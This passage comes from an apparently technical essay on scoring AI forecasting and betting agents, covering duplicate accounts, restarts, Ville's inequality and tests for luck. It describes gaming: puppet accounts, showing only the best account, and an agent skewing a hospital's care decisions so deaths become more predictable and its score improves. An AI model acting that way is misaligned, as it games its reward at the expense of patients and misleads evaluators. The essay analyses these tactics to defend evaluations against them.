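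If the number of copies is unknown, the evaluator can choose the best account on one set of questions and judge it on another, as FutureEval does with its bot team. The operator can then run as many copies as it likes, since early luck doesn't help the chosen account on new questions.

An operator can also raise an agent's relative score by adding accounts that forecast badly. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates puppet accounts for this purpose. Suppose an agent and 20 rivals all say 50%, and the agent's operator adds a puppet that says 1%. If the event happens, the agent's peer score rises by about 19 points. If it doesn't, the score falls by about 3. The rivals' scores change by the same amounts, so this works best on questions that few others answer.

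Rules that limit or count accounts per operator, including one-entry rules, bans and corrections for the number of copies, need verified identity. Even without verified identity, sybilproof betting pools ensure that an operator gains nothing by splitting a stake across accounts, but they don't stop it from publishing only its best account. Compulsory questions and a second round on new questions don't need verified identity either.

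FutureEval's rules, set out in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, allow one prize-eligible bot per user and require bot makers to let Metaculus inspect their code. The platform's general competition rules (Metaculus, 2025) ban entering through several email addresses, identities or devices, and winners may have to prove who they are. These checks matter most to people who want the prize money, since an operator who only wants an impressive record to show customers never has to claim a prize.

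### Restarts, top-ups and new versions

An operator can also run its copies one after another. Suppose an agent starts with $100, stakes its whole balance on each coin flip at even odds, and stops after three wins in a row. If the agent loses any flip, the operator opens a new account with another $100. The operator then shows only the successful account, which has grown from $100 to $800. This takes eight accounts on average, so the operator deposits an average of $800 and makes no profit on average.

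FutureEval's scoring gives bots some reason to restart under a new name. In the summer season, Metaculus let newcomers join at any time with 0 points, which put them in the middle of the leaderboard, so a bot with a negative total would gain by starting over. The gain is small, however. If bots' scores typically varied as much as the spring winner's, an average bot that could restart once at mid-season would add about 160 points to its expected total, while tenth place that spring required 3,750 points.

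Adding money to an agent's account makes its return ambiguous. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and loses half. Its operator then adds $1,000, and the agent gains 10%, finishing with $1,155.

| Calculation | Return |
|---|---|
| Final balance compared with the first deposit | +1,055% |
| Net profit divided by the first deposit | +55% |
| Net profit divided by all deposits | +5% |
| Growth before the top-up times growth after it (0.5 × 1.1) | −45% |

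The first figure counts the operator's deposit as profit. The last figure is the fairest measure of the agent's betting, because it doesn't depend on when the operator added money or how much. It also stays at −100% once the account has lost everything, however many times the operator refills it.

Changing an agent's model can have the opposite effect from a restart, because the new version inherits the old one's record. If an agent averages a Brier score of 0.15 over 400 questions and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that averages 0.25 over the next 100, the combined average is still only 0.17. FutureEval lets bot makers change models during a season, while Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed. An evaluator should keep a separate record for each version, and a combined one for the operator so that a new version doesn't give the operator a fresh start.

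A record's end date can also distort it. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if the event happens. An evaluator who scores all the questions settled by the end of 2026 will therefore include the events that have happened and leave out those that haven't, which favors agents that overstate the chances. Evaluators can avoid this by waiting until each question's planned closing date to score it.

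Sempere and Lawsen found a scoring rule that made this problem worse. Good Judgment Open and some other platforms averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question closes as "no" after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for those weeks. Giving the two weeks the same weight in both cases would make the honest forecast score best in expectation. The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and that its in-house superforecasters used a proper rule.

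### When a forecast changes the event

An agent that can influence events can make uncertain ones more predictable instead of looking for near-certain questions. This lowers *p*(1 − *p*), so even a proper score rewards it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it.

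No forecast can be accurate here. A forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a true risk of 20%, while a forecast of 70% or lower leads to no extra care and a true risk of 90%. The best expected Brier score, 0.13, comes from forecasting exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the one for the option it chooses. If the agent honestly says 20% with care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the agent's expected score is 0.16. If it says 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care and its expected score improves to 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

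Hudson proposes using at least two agents and giving each its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. Withholding care would make deaths more predictable for every agent, so the improvement in their scores would cancel out. For each option, the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast it receives. If one agent forecasts a 95% chance of survival with care and the other honestly forecasts 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the first agent's expected Brier score is worse than the second's by (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56.

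Hudson proves that if all the agents know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the decision-maker's preferred option, with honest forecasts for that option. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Forecasts for rejected options may still be somewhat inaccurate. The decision-maker must also follow the rule when forecasts conflict, even though this means ignoring the less favourable ones. With two agents, the decision-maker can often use the average forecast instead, but with three or more this can fail. In a simple simulated environment, models trained with the joint score didn't learn to manipulate decisions, and the same training removed manipulation that models had already learned.

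The agents also need to be independent. If two copies of one model tell the same lie, both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. An honest rival could profit by exposing the lie, but copies that always answer alike have no incentive to do so.

The result also depends on the agents having the same information. FutureEval's peer score likewise subtracts the average of the others' scores, but it wouldn't stop a bot from secretly fixing an event's outcome. If a bot makes a 50% event certain while its rivals still forecast 50%, it beats them by 0.25 on the Brier score, as much as its own score improves. To prevent this, an evaluator has to keep agents and their operators from acting on the events they forecast.

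## How much evidence a staked record contains

Even a record that includes every question, account and period can contain much less evidence than its length suggests. If an agent makes 99 bets of $1 and one bet of $99, half its money depends on a single outcome. The effective sample size measures how much evidence is left:

effective sample size = (sum of stakes)² / (sum of squared stakes).

The effective size in this case is 198²/9,900, or 3.96, so the stake-weighted average is about as uncertain as an average over four equal bets. If each bet has a 50% chance of winning, the standard error of the stake-weighted hit rate is 25 percentage points, instead of the 5 it would be with equal stakes. The ten-forecast example from the first section has an effective size of 4.5. Seven bets whose stakes double each time have an effective size of about three.

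*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, notes that Kish's approach assumes that weights are unrelated to outcomes. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for asking whether luck alone could explain a record, because an agent without skill can put its larger stakes on winners only by chance.

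The formula also treats all bets as equally risky, but long shots are riskier. A $10 bet at 10 cents adds as much variance to an agent's profit as a $30 bet at even odds. For a mixed record, the standard error of the ROI at fair prices is the square root of the sum of *s*²(1 − *q*)/*q* over all bets, divided by the total staked, where *s* is each bet's stake and *q* is its price.

The effective sample size also doesn't show how lopsided the luck is. In an example from MacKay, a forecaster who is always off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If one of the 100 questions has a weight of 99 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the worse forecaster wins about half the time, because the heavily weighted question practically decides the result.

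A record contains even less evidence when several of its bets depend on the same outcome. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 33.7% of traders in US zip codes that voted less than 40% Republican in 2024 made a profit, compared with 50.6% in zip codes that voted more than 60% Republican. Profits followed the local shift towards Trump since 2020, not long-standing partisanship, which suggests that the successful traders had simply bought more Trump contracts. An evaluator should therefore combine an agent's bets on related questions into one position before calculating the effective sample size.

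### Testing by betting

Growth in the bankroll is another measure of evidence. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes testing a set of probabilities by betting against them and reporting the factor by which the bettor multiplies the money at risk. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. An agent that bets at market prices is in effect running this test on the market, and the hypothesis it tests is that none of its bets has a positive edge.

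If that hypothesis is true and the bankroll can't fall below zero, the chance that it ever reaches *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*. This is Ville's inequality (1939). In the words of *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the odds of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets are "no more than 50/50".

To prove the bound, suppose the agent starts with a bankroll of 1 and stops betting as soon as its bankroll reaches *k*. It chooses each stake before it knows the outcome, so a bet without an edge can't raise its expected bankroll, whatever has happened before. After any number of bets, its expected bankroll is therefore at most 1. Let *P* be the chance that it has reached *k* by then. It holds at least *k* in those cases and at least zero in all others, so its expected bankroll is at least *kP*. Therefore *kP* ≤ 1, so *P* ≤ 1/*k*. This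 is true for any number of bets, so the bound covers the agent's whole future.

The proof holds however the agent sizes its bets. If an agent without an edge doubles its bet after a loss, the larger bet still has no expected profit.

The doubling agent from earlier needs 127 units to cover seven losses in a row. After twenty profitable series it has 147 units, or 1.157 times its starting bankroll. The bound is therefore 1/1.157 = 0.86, so the record is almost no evidence of skill. An evaluator who treated the twenty series as coin flips would have put the chance of such a record at about one in a million.

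The agent's actual chance of success at fair odds is 0.855, so the bound is nearly exact here. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026) show that the starting bankroll of 1 equals *kP* plus three expected amounts that account for the gap: the overshoot beyond the target, the loss from unfavourable odds, and the money left in runs that miss the target. For the doubling agent, *kP* is 0.989. The other 0.011 is the expected winnings it still holds if it stops after a failed series.

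De la Peña and colleagues show that if a share *ε* of the agent's starting bankroll is never at risk, the bound tightens to (1 − *ε*)/(*k* − *ε*). Suppose an agent starts with $1,000, commits in advance to risking no more than $100, and finishes with $1,100. The ordinary bound is 0.91, but the stricter one is 0.50, the same as if the agent had started with $100 and doubled it.

### How long skill takes to show

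To reach significance at the 5% level, an agent has to multiply its bankroll by 20. An agent that wins 55% of its bets at even odds and uses full Kelly staking would need about 600 bets to get there at its expected growth rate. One that wins 60% would need about 150. Shafer shows that the multiple is also a likelihood ratio. With full Kelly staking, it measures how many times more probable the outcomes were under the agent's forecasts than under the market's prices.

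Most of the betting records in earlier sections fall far short of this. The best KellyBench run gained 34%, which gives a bound of 0.75 even before adjusting for it being the best of 25 runs.

But a small multiple doesn't show that an agent lacks skill. In Todasco's LLMCoin pilot, bankrolls grew to about 6.7 times their starting value on average, so the bound is only 0.15. Yet the predictors were right 81.5% of the time over thousands of even-odds bets, far more often than coin flips would be. Because they staked cautiously, much of this evidence didn't show up in their bankrolls. The hit rate itself shows only that even odds were too generous, since most of the models they bet on answered nearly every question correctly.

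An evaluator can avoid the problem of cautious or manipulative staking by placing the bets itself. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that propose investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks. A fixed program bets on each factor's daily results, sizes every bet in advance and counts only results from after the agent submitted the factor. When a language model proposed the factors, three less strict procedures accepted 2.6 to 4.9 times as many factors as this program did whose edge proved too small after acceptance. The program's main drawback was delay, as a good factor waited about 500 trading days for acceptance.

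### Conditions for the bound

The agent must fix its stakes before the outcomes are available to it. Qu and colleagues note that a live test guarantees this but a replay of past data may not, because a language model may have been trained on data from that period.

The agent must also declare its starting bankroll. Otherwise an evaluator might calculate its return on only the money it used. If the doubling agent wins its first bet, it makes 1 unit on 1, a return of 100%. If it loses twice and wins its third bet, it makes 1 unit on 7, or 14%. At fair odds, its expected profit is zero, but its expected return measured this way is 60%, even counting the series that end in failure.

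Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, explain this with the covariance identity used earlier for stakes and results. If *G* is the profit and *K* the capital actually used, then

expected return = E(*G*) × E(1/*K*) + cov(*G*, 1/*K*).

They call the covariance the martingale index. It is positive when an agent uses more capital in the series that go badly, and it accounts for all of the doubling agent's 60% return. The agent's expected return on the declared 127 units is zero.

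Less obvious strategies have the same effect. In the d'Alembert, a casino system popular in the 19th century, players raise their stake by one unit after a loss and lower it by one after a win. Dimitrov and Shafer estimate that if the house keeps 1% of the money staked on average, a player who stops when two units ahead, or after 50 bets at the latest, finishes with a profit about 97% of the time.

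The operator also mustn't add money to rescue a losing agent. Shafer (2024), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, says a tester may decide to continue after looking at the results so far, as long as they risk no more capital than they initially committed. If an operator has topped up an account, an evaluator can still multiply its growth before the top-up by its growth afterwards, as in the previous section.

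Finally, the record must use odds the agent could have obtained. Suppose it shows a price of 50 cents for events with a 52% chance, when the agent could have bought only at 52 cents. If the agent stakes 20% of its bankroll on each of 100 such bets, its expected bankroll on paper grows to 2.2 times its starting value, and the bound rises from 1/*k* to 2.2/*k*. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) uses simulations against the available orders and live trading to check whether others could repeat successful Polymarket trades.

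### Combining accounts and restarts

An operator that runs twenty accounts with $100 each has in effect one bankroll of $2,000. If no bet has an edge, the combined bankroll has none either, so the same bound applies to the average multiple across the accounts, even if they make similar bets. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) adds that the evaluator must choose the weights in the average before seeing the data.

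Picking the best of the twenty accounts invalidates the bound, as it did the 5% test in the previous section. If nineteen accounts have gone broke, the survivor must have multiplied its money by 400 for the average to reach 20. The bound for that account alone is 0.25%, which matches the corrected threshold for twenty copies. The evaluator should also average the balances on a single date, because averaging each account's peak would count gains that some accounts later lost.

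Restarts need more care, because the number of accounts depends on the results. Take the operator from the previous section who opens $100 accounts until one reaches $800. Dividing the $800 by the total deposited gives a result that is biased upward, with an expected multiple of about 2.4 even at fair odds. An operator that succeeds on the first try reports a multiple of 8, while one that needs sixteen tries still reports 0.5.

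The solution is to declare the total budget first and count any money the operator doesn't use. With a budget of $2,000, success on the third account leaves $1,700 unused and pays $800, a multiple of 1.25. Success on the eighth gives a multiple of exactly 1. Over all possible results, including twenty failures, the expected multiple is 1.

An evaluator who screens many unrelated accounts also needs to correct for those that pass a test by luck. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied 13,241 Polymarket accounts that had bet on when events would happen. Of these, 7.8% made a profit significant at the 5% level, but the paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% had skill. Results on new questions help to identify the skilled accounts. Among accounts with a significant profit in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% also had one in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

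### Where the return came from

Ville's inequality provides a test of whether a bankroll has grown more than luck could easily explain, but it doesn't show how the agent achieved that growth. The record below illustrates three ways to look further. All bets are at even odds, and each stake is a percentage of the bankroll just before the bet.

| Week | Bet | Stated probability | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
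| 1 | 1 | 60% | 10% | Loss |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 20% | Win |
| 1 | 3 | 60% | 10% | Win |
| 1 | 4 | 70% | 10% | Loss |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 20% | Win |
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 10% | Loss |
| 2 | 7 | 60% | 20% | Win |
| 2 | 8 | 70% | 10% | Loss |
| 2 | 9 | 70% | 20% | Loss |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 20% | Win |
| 2 | 11 | 60% | 10% | Loss |
| 2 | 12 | 70% | 20% | Win |

A $100 bankroll would have grown to $129. Weighted by these percentages, 61% of the bets won and the return per unit staked was 22%.

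**Re-scoring at flat stakes** separates the choice of bets from their sizing. Six of the twelve bets won, so equal stakes would have broken even, and the whole 22% return came from sizing. Re-scoring can't distinguish skill from luck, either in that sizing or in the choice of bets by an agent that does profit at flat stakes.

One way to test the choice of bets is to keep the stakes and randomize the direction. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Gomez-Cram and colleagues ran on Polymarket accounts. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times, choosing at random whether it bought or sold on each event. They classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and 29% as lucky winners. On a separate set of events, 44% of the skilled accounts kept that label.

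As described, this test can make luck look like skill when an agent mostly buys favourites. Twenty contracts at 95 cents have a 36% chance of all winning if the prices are right and the events are independent. But randomly choosing the direction of each bet would match that result only about once in a million tries. A safer test keeps the agent's bets and redraws the outcomes, using each contract's price as its probability of winning.

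**Shuffling stakes within periods** tests whether the larger stakes went to the winning bets. The evaluator keeps the results fixed, randomly reassigns each week's stakes among that week's bets, and counts how often the shuffled record does at least as well as the real one. In week 1, both 20% stakes were on winners, which happens in 3 of the 15 possible arrangements. In week 2, three of the four 20% stakes were on the three winners, which also happens in 3 of 15. No arrangement does better in either week, so the chance that a shuffled record matches the real one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

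Shuffling within weeks prevents a growing bankroll or a run of easier questions from creating a false pattern across the record. But even a valid positive result wouldn't show whether the agent could identify which individual forecasts were reliable or only which types of question were easy. Shuffling within each type as well would distinguish these possibilities.

**Regressing the stake on the last result** reveals a problem with that 0.04. The evaluator fits the equation

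stake = *a* + *b* × (1 if the last bet lost, otherwise 0) + *c* × stated probability + *d* × price.

The price is constant here, so it drops out of the regression. The agent always staked 10% after a win and 20% after a loss, whether it stated 60% or 70%. The regression therefore gives a *b* of 10 percentage points and a *c* of zero. The larger stakes reflected the previous loss and contained no information about the next event.

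Loss chasing also biases the shuffle test. Each large stake follows a loss, usually in the same week, so the week's other bets contain slightly fewer wins on average than the week as a whole, and the large stake seems to land on winners too often. An agent without skill that followed this rule for a year, with six bets a week, would score about two and a half standard deviations above the shuffled records on average. Treating the year as a single period would nearly remove this bias, but would bring back the problem of a growing bankroll. Ville's inequality holds for any staking rule, and here it gives a bound of 0.77, so the record contains almost no evidence of an edge.

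The regression can miss chasing because an agent may state higher probabilities after a loss to justify larger stakes, and controlling for stated probability would then hide the effect. A second regression, with stated probability as the outcome, can detect this. An agent that always bets the same dollar amount will also appear to chase, as in the slot-machine study, so the evaluator should check the dollar amounts too. For a Kelly bettor, the best control is the Kelly share implied by the stated probability and the price, because the bettor's stake doesn't change linearly with the price.

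Even a clearly positive *b* could mean that the agent is chasing losses out of habit or that it is responding sensibly to a target. The rerun test described earlier is needed to tell which.
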